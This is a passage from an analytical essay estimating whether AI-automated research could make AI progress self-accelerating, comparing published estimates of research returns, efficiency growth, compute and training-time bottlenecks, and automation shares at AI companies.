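If research effort in a field doubles once a year and efficiency doubles 1.5 times a year, $r$ is 1.5. (These growth rates are logarithmic, so a quantity that doubles every year has a growth rate of 0.69 and one that triples has a rate of 1.1.)

The method assumes balanced growth, meaning that research effort has grown at a steady rate for long enough that efficiency also grows at a steady rate. Otherwise the ratio can be badly wrong. Suppose the true $r$ is 1 and research effort and efficiency both grow 20% a year. If research effort suddenly starts doubling every year, the ratio initially falls to 0.26 because efficiency growth takes time to catch up. If growth in research effort suddenly slows, the ratio is too high for a while. For AI companies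 the ratio may well be too low, because their staff numbers have grown very fast since ChatGPT came out in late 2022.

*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) reviews methods that avoid this assumption by fitting Jones's equation to a field's whole history. Few fields have the detailed data these methods need. Computer chess is an exception because the developers of the open-source program Stockfish update it often, and researchers can measure how much less computing each version needs to play equally well.

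Research effort is harder to measure. For chess, it could mean the people who work on the best chess programs, or everyone who works on game-playing programs. In a new field, the narrower count often grows much faster because it starts from a lower base, and faster growth in effort gives a lower $r$. Erdil and colleagues report that often no measure of research effort explains the data significantly better than assuming effort makes no difference. This is a serious problem for the simple method, because dividing one growth rate by another always produces a number, even when the data can't show that the two are related.

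### The published values

Tadepalli compares a new estimate of $r$ with several earlier ones. Two come from the research organisation Forethought. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025) estimated $r$ from how fast efficiency had doubled in different areas of software, and Davidson and Thomas Houlden (2025) based their estimate on computer vision. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates $r$ separately for several kinds of AI.

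| Estimate | Field | $r$ | Range | Efficiency gain when cumulative research doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 1.8-fold |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 2.3-fold |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 2.4-fold |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 3.7-fold |
| Eth and Davidson | Several areas of software | – | 1–4 | 2-fold to 16-fold |
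| Tadepalli | AI, mainly the cost of running models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 2.1-fold |

Only the range for language models lies entirely above one. That estimate is the most relevant to today's AI, but its measure of research effort is weak because Ho and Whitfill used publications on natural language processing, which leaves out work in neighbouring fields. The Transformer, for example, relies on residual connections, an idea heavily inspired by computer vision.

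They also tried a measure based on OpenAI's staff and computing power from 2022 to 2025. Staff grew at a logarithmic rate of 0.85 a year (2.3-fold) and compute at 1.3 (3.7-fold). Compute took about two-thirds of research spending, so it gets two-thirds of the weight. With efficiency growing at 1.1, or threefold a year, the calculation is

$$r = \frac{1.1}{0.67 \times 1.3 + 0.33 \times 0.85} \approx 0.96$$

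Ho and Whitfill therefore estimate $r$ at 1.89 or 0.96 for language models, depending mainly on what they count as research. The lower figure is also flawed, because it leaves out academic work that OpenAI benefits from. Staff and computing power have probably grown more slowly at universities, so including universities would raise the estimate.

### How fast does efficiency grow?

The growth of efficiency is no better known. The table compares five estimates and shows the $r$ each would give if research effort grew 2.4-fold a year, as Tadepalli assumes. Tadepalli uses the first four.

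| What researchers measured | Efficiency growth per year | Resulting $r$ |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model improvements that help equally at any scale, 2012–2023 | 1.09-fold | 0.1 |
| Compute to train a vision model to a fixed score | 2.5-fold | 1.1 |
| Compute to pre-train a language model to a fixed level, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 1.2 |
| Compute to run a model at a fixed score on science questions | 3.2-fold | 1.4 |
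| Compute for all of training, including post-training (Epoch AI's best guess) | 10-fold | 2.7 |

The last figure comes from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), which gives an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. Across the published estimates for pre-training, the error bars run from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year.

A lack of data causes much of the spread. Companies often keep their training compute secret, and most benchmarks become too easy before they can show a long trend. A common approach is to pick a level of capability, find models that reached it with less and less compute, and fit a trend line, often to only a handful of models. This can give absurd results. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the training compute. If that rate of improvement lasted a year, efficiency would rise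 more than 200 million-fold.

Other researchers fit a statistical model to many AI models at once. The result depends less on any single pair of models but requires more assumptions. One such analysis assumes that every company's software is equally good at any given time, which is clearly false. Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting this could make the estimated growth up to nine times slower. Benchmarks may also exaggerate progress if companies train their models to do well on them, while the estimates probably miss some real gains because of a lack of public data on post-training.

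The estimates also measure different things. Chan and colleagues point out that existing estimates of $r$ for AI research mostly use training efficiency, while the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on inference efficiency. Nobody knows whether research improves both at the same rate. Falling prices are only a rough guide to inference efficiency, partly because hardware also gets cheaper. Tadepalli's 3.2-fold figure removes the effect of hardware, but it covers a small set of open models over a short period.

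If efficiency grew 10-fold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Epoch AI doubts that changes in the models' design could explain so much. Part of the gain probably comes from better data, in particular from training small models on the output of larger ones. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. Reproducing a known capability this way takes much less compute, but a company still has to train the larger model first. Some other gains appear only when companies train at a larger scale, so those gains might not continue if the stock of chips were fixed.

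A narrower measure is the training time needed to reach a fixed target. Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms cut the time needed to match GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. Growth in algorithmic efficiency of a few-fold a year therefore seems fairly secure, at least for tasks as simple as GPT-2's. But with growth in that range, $r$ could easily be above or below one.

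### Tadepalli's calibration

Tadepalli estimates both conditions for acceleration under partial automation as ratios, each of which must exceed one. The efficiency returns measure whether AI gets cheaper to run fast enough, and the capability returns measure whether AI takes over new tasks fast enough.

To estimate the efficiency returns, Tadepalli averages the first four estimates of efficiency growth in the previous table, giving half the weight to the cost of running models. The average is a logarithmic rate of 0.92, or 2.5-fold a year. Staff at the leading companies grew at a rate of 0.86, so the ratio is 1.07. An error of about 7% in either number could put the ratio below one.

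For the capability returns, Tadepalli needs to know how fast the human-only share of research shrinks. Anthropic has published only totals from its automation index, without the list of tasks, so Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons. The calculation assumes that a model can do every task shorter than its time horizon and no task that is longer. It also assumes that the hours of work in long tasks thin out in a regular way, so that each doubling of the time horizon automates the same fraction of whatever work remains. In the baseline case this fraction is 60%. The capability returns are then

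$$r_C = \frac{k\,s\,g_h}{(1-\sigma)\,g_R}$$

where $g_h$ is the growth rate of time horizons, $s$ is the share of that growth that comes from software, and $k$ says how quickly long tasks thin out. Growth from larger training runs doesn't count, because the model holds the stock of chips fixed.

| Input | Baseline | Range | Uncertainty removed by learning it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency growth | 0.92 | 0.42–2.02 | 45% |
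| Research staff growth ($g_R$) | 0.86 | 0.64–1.15 | 11% |
| Time-horizon growth ($g_h$) | 1.93 | 1.57–2.36 | 0% |
| Software's share of time-horizon growth ($s$) | 0.46 | 0.31–0.71 | 1% |
| Thinning of long tasks ($k$) | 1.31 | 0.52–1.87 | 2% |
| Elasticity of substitution ($\sigma$) | 0.61 | 0–0.83 | 2% |

At the baseline, capability returns are 3.45, so each doubling of cumulative research would raise the human ceiling on research output about 11-fold, although a twofold rise would be enough.

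This apparently comfortable margin rests on thin data. The value of $k$ comes from 15 timed METR tasks that took people more than four hours, the longest of which took 18.5 hours. Research projects can last for months, and leaving them out probably makes long tasks look rarer than they are. METR also chose the tasks to test AI models, so they may not resemble the mix of work at an AI company. The capability returns would be about 1.4 if $k$ alone were at the bottom of its range, and about 1.3 if $\sigma$ alone were zero. If both were that low, the returns would be 0.5 and the condition would fail.

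Tadepalli drew random values for all six inputs 200,000 times to see how often both conditions held. The efficiency returns had a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52 and were above one in 56% of draws. The capability returns had a 95% interval of 0.60 to 8.22 and were above one in 85% of draws. Both conditions held in 49% of draws, only the capability condition in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in 7%.

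The 49% is the share of draws that met both conditions, from ranges chosen to cover the published evidence. Tadepalli warns that it is not the probability of a software intelligence explosion, because such noisy data, from past rather than current AI development, can't support a precise probability. The share is close to half mainly because the baseline efficiency returns are so close to one. If the draws were centred on Epoch AI's figure of 10-fold yearly growth in efficiency, with the same relative spread, nearly all of them would meet the efficiency condition and about 85% would meet both.

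Efficiency growth is the largest source of uncertainty in the simulation. Learning its true value would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether both conditions hold, compared with 24% for the other five inputs together. The rest comes from how the inputs combine. Both conditions held in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth, and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

Tadepalli considers the finding that efficiency is the likelier bottleneck more robust, because efficiency returns were lower than capability returns in 80% of the simulation's draws. But this finding also depends on the disputed growth rate. At 10-fold a year, efficiency returns would be 2.7, above the simulation's median of 2.0 for capability returns.

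The choice of research input matters more than the 11% attributed to it, because the simulation covers only a narrow range for it. Research and engineering staff across the whole sector grew about 23% a year, much more slowly than at the leading companies. Dividing by that rate would raise the efficiency returns to 4.4, while counting compute for experiments as well as staff would lower them to 0.8. The periods also differ, since the staff figures begin in late 2022 and some of the efficiency figures go back to 2012.

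### What a better model adds to research

Cunningham and colleagues test whether the feedback is already strong enough to sustain itself. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one scale. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7 and 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out with Claude Code in February 2025.

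Their condition multiplies $r$ by how much a more capable model adds to research effort and by how much better algorithms add to capability. For $r$ they use 1, since algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. Across past models, the index rises by about 4.5 points when training compute doubles, or 6.5 points per unit of logarithmic growth. They assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute. One extra point must therefore raise research effort by at least

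$$\frac{1}{1 \times 6.5} \approx 0.15$$

or 15%. The reason is that gaining a point takes about 15% more algorithmic efficiency, which also makes further improvements about 15% harder to find. If the better model adds at least 15% to research effort, the company can keep up its rate of progress without more staff or chips.

To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues assume that AI gave engineers no clear uplift in February 2025 and use the fourfold uplift from Anthropic's later staff survey, although they think it very likely too high. Spread over 16 points, this is

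$$\frac{\ln 4}{16} \approx 0.087$$

or about 9% a point. The feedback is then 0.56 of what it would need to be. The next table applies the same calculation to other uplifts.

| Total uplift over 16 points | Gain per point | $r$ needed for the feedback to sustain itself |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold | 2% | 7.3 |
| 2-fold | 4% | 3.6 |
| 4-fold | 9% | 1.8 |
| 12-fold | 15% | 1.0 |

Even 9% is generous, because it treats a fourfold gain in what people produce as a fourfold gain in all research effort. Experiments also need compute, which a better model doesn't automatically supply. If labour counted for a third of research effort, the gain would be about 3% per point. The two numbers are also for different models, since the survey asked about Claude Mythos Preview and the 16-point difference is for Claude Opus 4.8.

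On the other hand, an average over more than a year could hide a recent increase. Suppose AI had made researchers 1.5 times as productive after the first eight points and four times as productive after all sixteen. The gain over the last eight would be 12% a point, much closer to the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is probably rising, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

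### Can a higher r close the gap?

The 15% threshold also depends on $r$ being 1. It would fall to about 8% with Ho and Whitfill's value of 1.89 for language models. The estimated gain of 9% would then exceed the threshold, so the feedback would already sustain itself.

But this combines two different measures of research effort. In both studies, efficiency grows about threefold a year, so the difference in $r$ comes mainly from research inputs. Cunningham and colleagues count staff and compute at AI companies, which roughly tripled each year. Ho and Whitfill, who estimate an $r$ of 1.89, count publications across a whole field. Under balanced growth, their estimate implies that research effort grew only about 1.8-fold a year.

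If research effort means the work of a whole field, the 9% has to change too. A model that quadruples the output of Anthropic's staff doesn't quadruple the output of every university and company in the field, many of which use AI less. Ho and Whitfill's other estimate, 0.96, is a better substitute because it is also based on a company's staff and compute. Using it would raise the threshold slightly, to 16%.

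Faster efficiency growth is a more serious challenge to the 15% threshold. If efficiency grows 10-fold a year while research inputs triple, $r$ is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, without any change in how research effort is measured. The 9% estimate would exceed that threshold, but the 3% estimate, which allows for the compute that experiments need, would not. On balance, the evidence therefore suggests that the feedback was too weak to sustain itself when Cunningham and colleagues made their calculation, but how far it fell short is uncertain.

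### Data that only the companies have

AI companies could narrow these ranges considerably, partly with records they presumably already keep:

- **Efficiency.** Public estimates of training compute are poor for models released since 2024. Companies could publish the compute they use for pre-training and post-training, and how much compute they need to run a model at a fixed level of performance. Tadepalli's simulation suggests that the second figure would be the most valuable.
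- **Research inputs.** Besides the division of research spending, Cunningham and colleagues ask for its yearly total, staff numbers by role and seniority, and an index of input prices, because compute gets cheaper while wages don't.
- **The value of a better model.** A company could randomly give some teams a new model while others kept the previous one. This would measure the gain per index point much more directly than a survey. It would also avoid a problem in METR's trial, because nobody would have to work without AI.
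- **Labour and compute.** Managers could estimate how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Their answers would be cheap to collect but would still be opinions. Randomly varying teams' staff and compute would give better evidence at a much higher cost.
- **Tasks.** Anthropic could publish the ratings for its 378 categories of work, along with how long typical tasks take. Tadepalli's calculation could then use real AI research instead of METR's test tasks.

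Even with better records of past growth, dividing one growth rate by another may become less reliable as AI takes over more of the work. The method relies on balanced growth, and OpenAI's 100-fold increase in the share of research compute for internal coding is the opposite of that. Ho and Whitfill therefore favour experiments, such as giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much they improve the software.

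## Could experiments, training time or data hold the feedback back?

Tadepalli's two conditions for acceleration cover only whether AI labour can replace human labour. They leave out experimental and training compute, so a company could meet both conditions and still slow down because it has too few chips to test its ideas. Training time and data could also limit progress, no matter how many AI researchers the company can run.

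### Experimental compute

AI researchers mostly find out whether an idea works by trying it. If a company gets ten times as many researchers but no more chips for experiments, each researcher can run only a tenth as many experiments. The extra researchers are useful only if more thought can make up for having fewer experiments each, for example by helping them pick more promising ideas to test.

How well extra labour can make up for limited experimental compute depends on the elasticity of substitution between the two. The table shows how much research output rises when labour grows and compute stays fixed, assuming that 1% more of either input initially adds 0.5% to output.

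| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.89 | 2.9 | 7.3 | 325 |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 | No limit |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate this elasticity from the choices that OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each for one company in one year. If wages rise relative to the price of compute and companies respond by using much more compute per employee, compute is a good substitute for labour. In symbols,

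$$\ln\left(\frac{E}{L}\right) = \sigma \ln\left(\frac{w}{p}\right) + \text{constant}$$

where $E$ is experimental compute, $L$ is the number of staff, $w$ is the wage and $p$ is the price of compute. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over the decade, and compute per employee rose even faster. The estimate of $\sigma$ was 2.58, which means that when wages double relative to the price of compute, companies use six times as much compute per employee. With an elasticity that high, a growing AI workforce could keep speeding up research on a fixed stock of chips.

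But an experiment on a small model may not show what works in a large one. Whitfill and Wu therefore also counted how many experiments near the size of a company's best models its chips could support. The price of such an experiment rose faster than wages because the models kept getting bigger, yet companies didn't replace experiments with staff. With this measure, the estimated elasticity of substitution between researchers and experiments was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

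If the elasticity is below one, acceleration on a fixed stock of chips would require ideas to get easier to find as technology improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because a human staff of constant size could then set off an explosion without AI. More efficient algorithms don't solve the problem because, as Chan and colleagues point out, in this analysis they reduce the compute needed for experiments and full-size training runs by the same proportion.

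The two estimates stayed far apart when Whitfill and Wu used only data from 2020 onwards, or only DeepMind's data. A different way of calculating compute prices lowered the higher estimate to 0.89. In theory, extra labour eventually stops helping at that value, unlike at the original higher estimate, but the table shows that the limit could be very far away.

Research compute is the weakest part of the data. Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. Under this assumption, the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run never changes, so the input used for the lower estimate doesn't vary in the data. They acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio of research to training compute has changed a lot.

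### Where research compute goes

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models. The largest final run, for GPT-4.5, probably used 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. The totals come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so they include projections for the last few months of the year.

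*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) reports a similar split at two much smaller Chinese companies, which disclosed their spending when they went public.

| Company | R&D compute spending | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |

Companies behind the frontier should need fewer experiments because they can copy what has worked for others. MiniMax's share fits this idea, but Z.ai's doesn't. MiniMax's share depends heavily on its video models, whose training cost is uncertain. Without them, the share would be about 12%.

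These figures don't show whether labour can replace experiments. Companies would spend heavily on experiments if experiments were essential, but also if compute were a cheap substitute for scarce researchers. The split suggests that most experiments are much smaller than a full training run. OpenAI surely tested more than nine ideas in 2024, but its R&D compute outside the final training runs was only enough to repeat those runs about nine times.

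The ratio of experimental to training compute also seems to change. GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, while OpenAI's total spending on R&D compute was on course to rise from $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Whitfill and Wu's data end before this, but it still makes it harder to accept their assumption that the ratio was constant in earlier years.

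### Getting more out of each experiment

If researchers can predict what will work at full size from experiments a thousandth as large, the same chips can run a thousand times as many useful experiments. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and that more research could improve these extrapolations.

In Whitfill and Wu's model, though, a fixed ability to extrapolate, however good, multiplies the number of useful experiments only once, so it doesn't remove the limit. To keep research speeding up, AI would have to keep getting better at extrapolating as the AI workforce grew.

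Small experiments can also mislead. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues published a rule for dividing extra training compute between making a model bigger and giving it more text. A 2022 study, known as Chinchilla after its model, found that the rule put too little into text. One reason was that Kaplan's experiments had been too small. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues calculate in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that, at the scale of 2023's large training runs, a developer following the old rule would have needed 3.7 times as much compute for the same result.

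Choosing experiments better would speed up research, but only up to a point. Suppose one idea in ten works. A researcher who could reject half the bad ideas in advance would need an average of 5.5 tests for each success instead of ten, and would make progress about 1.8 times as fast on the same chips. Even a researcher with perfect judgement would make progress only ten times as fast, unless the ideas themselves got better.

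Current agents don't seem especially good at saving compute. In METR's NanoGPT test, experiments made up most of the cost for most agents, but not for the human contributors. Better agents might work more like those contributors, though there is little evidence yet of how far extra thought can replace experiments.

Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) cites a range of 0.5 to 2 for $r$ after allowing for the limit on experiments. Ignoring human obstacles such as regulation, it gives about a 50% chance that software feedback alone could sustain an acceleration. That estimate is a judgement based on much the same uncertain evidence, so it doesn't resolve the disagreement between Whitfill and Wu's estimates.

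### Algorithms that need large training runs

Even if a company could test every idea, some of the best ideas might be useful only in large training runs. Algorithmic progress would then depend on growth in training compute.

An earlier study estimated that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level fell 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues looked for the sources of this gain. They took a small Transformer, changed one component at a time and measured how much compute it needed to reach the same level. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. Together, the changes they tested gave a 7.9-fold gain over an LSTM, the type of network that Transformers replaced. This was less than the 21.7-fold gain they would have got by multiplying the separate gains.

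They then trained both types of network at a range of sizes. To reach a modest level of performance, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer, but to reach a higher level it needed 29 times as much. Extending these trends to the large training runs of 2023 gives a much larger gain:

| Change | Estimated gain at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early Transformers | 352-fold |
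| Better split between model size and text | 3.7-fold |
| Changes that help equally at any scale | 2.6-fold |
| All together | about 3,360-fold |

The first two changes account for about 10 of the nearly 12 doublings in the total, or 88%. In small training runs of $10^{16}$ operations, all the algorithmic progress of the period might amount to a gain of only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain from a decade of Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips.

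This is a serious problem for estimates of $r$. They come from a period when training compute was growing quickly, so some of the gains they attribute to researchers may have appeared only because companies trained bigger models. Chan and colleagues expect this to bias the estimates upwards. In the extreme case, only changes that help equally at any scale would count. The gain would then be 2.6-fold over 11 years, or 1.09-fold a year, which is the lowest growth rate in Tadepalli's calibration and would put $r$ at about 0.1.

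The evidence for this extreme case is thin. The largest Transformer in the experiments had only 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so the 352-fold gain is extrapolated far beyond the sizes tested. Gundlach and colleagues didn't run experiments on better training data, so some of the missing progress may have nothing to do with scale. Their study also ends in 2023, before companies began training models to reason at length.

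### What would happen without new chips?

In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues use a deliberately extreme formula to show what scale-dependent progress could mean for a company with a fixed stock of chips:

$$C = \min(A, T) \cdot T$$

Capability $C$ depends on the quality of algorithms $A$ and on training compute $T$. Better algorithms help only until $A$ reaches $T$.

| Algorithms ($A$) | Training compute ($T$) | Capability ($C$) |
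|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 5,000 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

Suppose automation lets a company raise $A$ from 50 to 1,000 while $T$ stays at 100. Capability doubles and then stops rising, although algorithms have improved twentyfold. If the company later gets ten times as much training compute, capability rises a hundredfold at once, because it can finally use the algorithms it already has.

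Cunningham and colleagues suggest another explanation for the pattern that Gundlach and colleagues found. Developers may have discovered algorithms that suit large training runs because they kept building larger ones. They had little reason to look for methods that work best in small runs, and without large runs they couldn't have tested methods that need them. A company with a fixed stock of chips, or an AI system told to improve itself on those chips, would direct its research differently.

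The NanoGPT speedrun gives this explanation some support. Its contributors, who work towards a small, fixed target, made training over 20 times as fast in about two years. Some of their methods may be useful only in the contest, but progress was clearly possible when people aimed for it. It is much harder to know whether small runs offer enough room for the enormous improvements of an intelligence explosion.

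The leading companies' stocks of chips are still growing. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. But industry-wide investment was already approaching $1 trillion a year in May 2026, and Epoch AI argues that producing chips at a much faster rate would require dramatic economic changes. Local opposition also led to the cancellation of at least 20 US data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, slower growth in chip stocks would slow algorithmic progress as well.

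### Training time

If each generation of models needed a new three-month training run that could start only after the previous one finished, there could be at most four generations a year, however quickly AI researchers found improvements.

Training runs have been getting longer. Epoch AI finds that those of the leading language models have grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and expects this to stop around 2027, when they reach about nine months. A company that trains for longer does more computing by the time it finishes, but has to start earlier, with worse chips and algorithms. In a simple version of this trade-off, the value of a run of length $D$ is proportional to

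$$D e^{-gD}$$

where $g$ is the combined logarithmic growth rate of chips and algorithms. The best length is $1/g$. If algorithms improve threefold a year and chips 1.35-fold, $g$ is 1.4 and the best length is 0.71 years, or about 8.6 months, which matches Epoch AI's median.

The same calculation shows why training time might not stop an acceleration. If algorithms improved ten times as fast, the best length for a training run would fall to about a month, because a company that trained for longer would miss too many improvements.

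The more a company uses an efficiency gain to shorten training, the less each new model improves on the last. Suppose a company makes training four times as efficient. It could train a model as good as its last one in a quarter of the time, or use the whole gain to train a better model in the same time. It could also halve the length of the run and use the remaining twofold gain to improve the model.

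Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) finds that retraining would delay an acceleration without preventing it. The size of the delay depends on how long training runs are when full automation begins:

| Length of training runs at the start | Delay from retraining | Minimum length of the explosion |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | Takes about twice as long | 7 months |
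| 100 days | Takes about three times as long | 10 months |

The minimum lengths hold except under very extreme assumptions. A more theoretical version of the analysis predicts a shorter delay because it assumes that companies have already shortened their training runs as the explosion approaches. But training runs have recently been getting longer, so the 100-day case seems the better guide for now. Forethought describes the work as a rough research note, and its model can't show whether real training methods would keep working in ever shorter runs.

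A company can also improve an existing model without training a new one from scratch. It can do more post-training, which teaches the model to follow instructions and solve problems, or connect the model to better tools. GPT-5 is a partial example, since OpenAI relied more on post-training and used less total training compute than for GPT-4.5. Chan and colleagues consider it unclear how much such methods can improve a model. If the gains on the same underlying model eventually shrink, the company will have to wait for another long training run.

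### Data

Language models first learn from text that people have written. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress past 2028. Human experts can write extra examples, but they may struggle to produce useful ones for a model that is already better than they are.

In mathematics and programming, companies can train models without people supplying the solutions. A model attempts many problems, a computer checks the answers, and the model learns from the attempts that succeeded. Much of AI research suits this method, because an agent can change some training code, run it and see whether the result improved.

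Feedback is much slower in a field such as biology. If testing a program takes a minute, an agent can run up to 1,440 tests a day, each building on the last, but if a laboratory experiment takes two weeks, the agent can run only 26 in a row in a year. More laboratories would allow more experiments at once, but an experiment that depends on an earlier result would still have to wait for it. Laboratory experiments may also cost more and give noisier results.

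Cunningham and colleagues cite the researcher Beren Millidge's argument that most of the progress usually credited to better algorithms is really progress in data. Some of these gains, such as those from removing low-quality text before training, seem to be available only once. Post-training data might be easier to keep improving, since AI systems can help create new practice problems. Earlier research found that most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from the same data, in which case a data shortage would matter less.

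A lack of data is therefore a weaker reason to doubt that progress will speed up in AI research than in other fields. The main exception is judgement about which research directions are worth pursuing. Nobody can automatically check whether a direction was worth a year of work, so models have few quick results to learn this judgement from.

### Temporary spurts

Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts when AI can improve only some of the algorithms. These spurts could at first look like a lasting acceleration.

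Suppose training a model requires two processes, with efficiencies $A_1$ and $A_2$, and AI can improve only the second. Their compute costs add up, so overall efficiency $A$ follows

$$\frac{1}{A} = \frac{1}{A_1} + \frac{1}{A_2}$$

The table starts with a training run that uses 100 units of compute, 90 of them for the process that AI can improve.

| Efficiency of the process AI can improve | Total compute needed | Overall gain from a further 1% improvement |
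|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.90% |
| 2 | 55 | 0.82% |
| 4 | 32.5 | 0.69% |
| 8 | 21.3 | 0.53% |
| 16 | 15.6 | 0.36% |
| Unlimited | 10 | 0% |

Early on, AI would seem able to improve nearly everything at this company. When the process it can improve first doubles in efficiency, the company's overall efficiency almost doubles. But the other process still uses 10 units, so the total gain can't exceed tenfold until AI learns to improve that process too.

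A spurt can also end because an algorithm nears the best possible performance, or because agents run out of easier improvements, as in the apple-picking model. An acceleration could therefore come from one unusually easy part of the work. To tell whether it is likely to last, a company would need to know which algorithms AI was improving and how much further each could improve.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

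The research feedback needs only what Cunningham and colleagues call narrow capabilities, which help find better algorithms. Broad capabilities, which are useful in the wider economy, may not improve as quickly.

For example, if the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency rises by 10% with each generation of models, but the effect of better algorithms on broad capabilities falls by 20%, the growth rate of broad capabilities falls by 12% per generation ($1.1 \times 0.8 = 0.88$). AI's progress at most other jobs would slow down even as research kept speeding up.

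Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. A narrow acceleration could still have large effects, because it would probably extend to other work that computers can check, including software and much of mathematics. But agents that are excellent at raising benchmark scores might remain weaker at making the major breakthroughs that let a model learn efficiently in a new environment.

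If AI research itself came to depend on such breakthroughs, the narrow acceleration would slow too. But an agent trying only to raise a score might discover a method that lets models learn from very few examples, or keep learning while people use them. Such a method would reduce the need for data in fields where feedback is slow, and could quickly turn narrow progress into broad progress.

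## How soon could AI take over the remaining work, and how fast would progress then be?

Anthropic's index measures the share of research that Claude led in a particular month, but forecasting also requires an estimate of how quickly AI will take over the rest. Companies have published too few measurements to extrapolate from. Tadepalli therefore uses the growth of time horizons, which has a longer record, and converts it into a rate at which the human-only share shrinks.

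### From longer tasks to less human work

Suppose someone sorted every hour of work at an AI company by the length of the task it belonged to. A 200-hour project would add 200 hours at the long end, and a two-hour bug fix would add two hours near the short end. If a model can do every task up to its time horizon and nothing longer, the human-only share of work is the share of hours spent on tasks longer than that.

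Tadepalli assumes that, beyond a few hours, this share follows a Pareto tail, a curve that economists often use for the incomes of the very rich:

$$1-\alpha = B\,h^{-k}$$

Here $1-\alpha$ is the human-only share, $h$ is the time horizon, $B$ is a constant and $k$ measures how quickly tasks become rarer as they get longer. Doubling the horizon multiplies the human-only share by $2^{-k}$. With $k = 1.31$, this factor is 0.40, so each doubling automates about 60% of the remaining work, whether the horizon goes from eight hours to 16 or from one month to two.

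Suppose people still have to do half the work at a company. If the time horizon keeps doubling about 2.8 times a year, as it has recently, about 4% of the work would be left for people after a year. But Tadepalli attributes only 46% of the growth in time horizons to better software, and the rest to larger training runs. If the stock of chips stopped growing and only software improved, about 16% of the work would be left after a year.

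The result is sensitive to $k$:

| $k$ | Remaining work automated per doubling | Left after a year at the recent trend | Left after a year if only software improves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 30% | 18% | 32% |
| 1.31 | 60% | 4% | 16% |
| 1.87 | 73% | 1% | 10% |

Under this formula the human-only share never reaches zero, so Tadepalli's model can't predict when full automation would happen. At the baseline, the share falls by a factor of ten every 11 months, which means it would go from 50% to 0.5% in under two years. Tadepalli also calls the model unsuited to analysing what would happen after full automation.

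### Checking the conversion against company data

Between February and August 2026, the share of AI R&D that Claude led at Anthropic rose from less than 1% to about 26%, so the portion that people led or shared fell from about 99% to 74%. At the recent trend, Tadepalli's conversion would have given a fall from 99% to 28% over the same six months.

Google DeepMind's figures changed even more slowly. Autonomous agents submitted 7.5% of pull requests in April and 11.9% about half a year later, so people's share fell from 92.5% to 88.1%. The conversion would have predicted about 26%.

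The fitted curve's starting level doesn't match Anthropic's index either. Tasks longer than four hours account for 74% of the hours in the test tasks used to estimate $k$. Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours in early 2026, and at that horizon the curve leaves only about 18% of the work to people. In that index, however, Claude led almost none of the work. The curve is much closer to the share of work in which Claude at least collaborates, which was over 90% in August.

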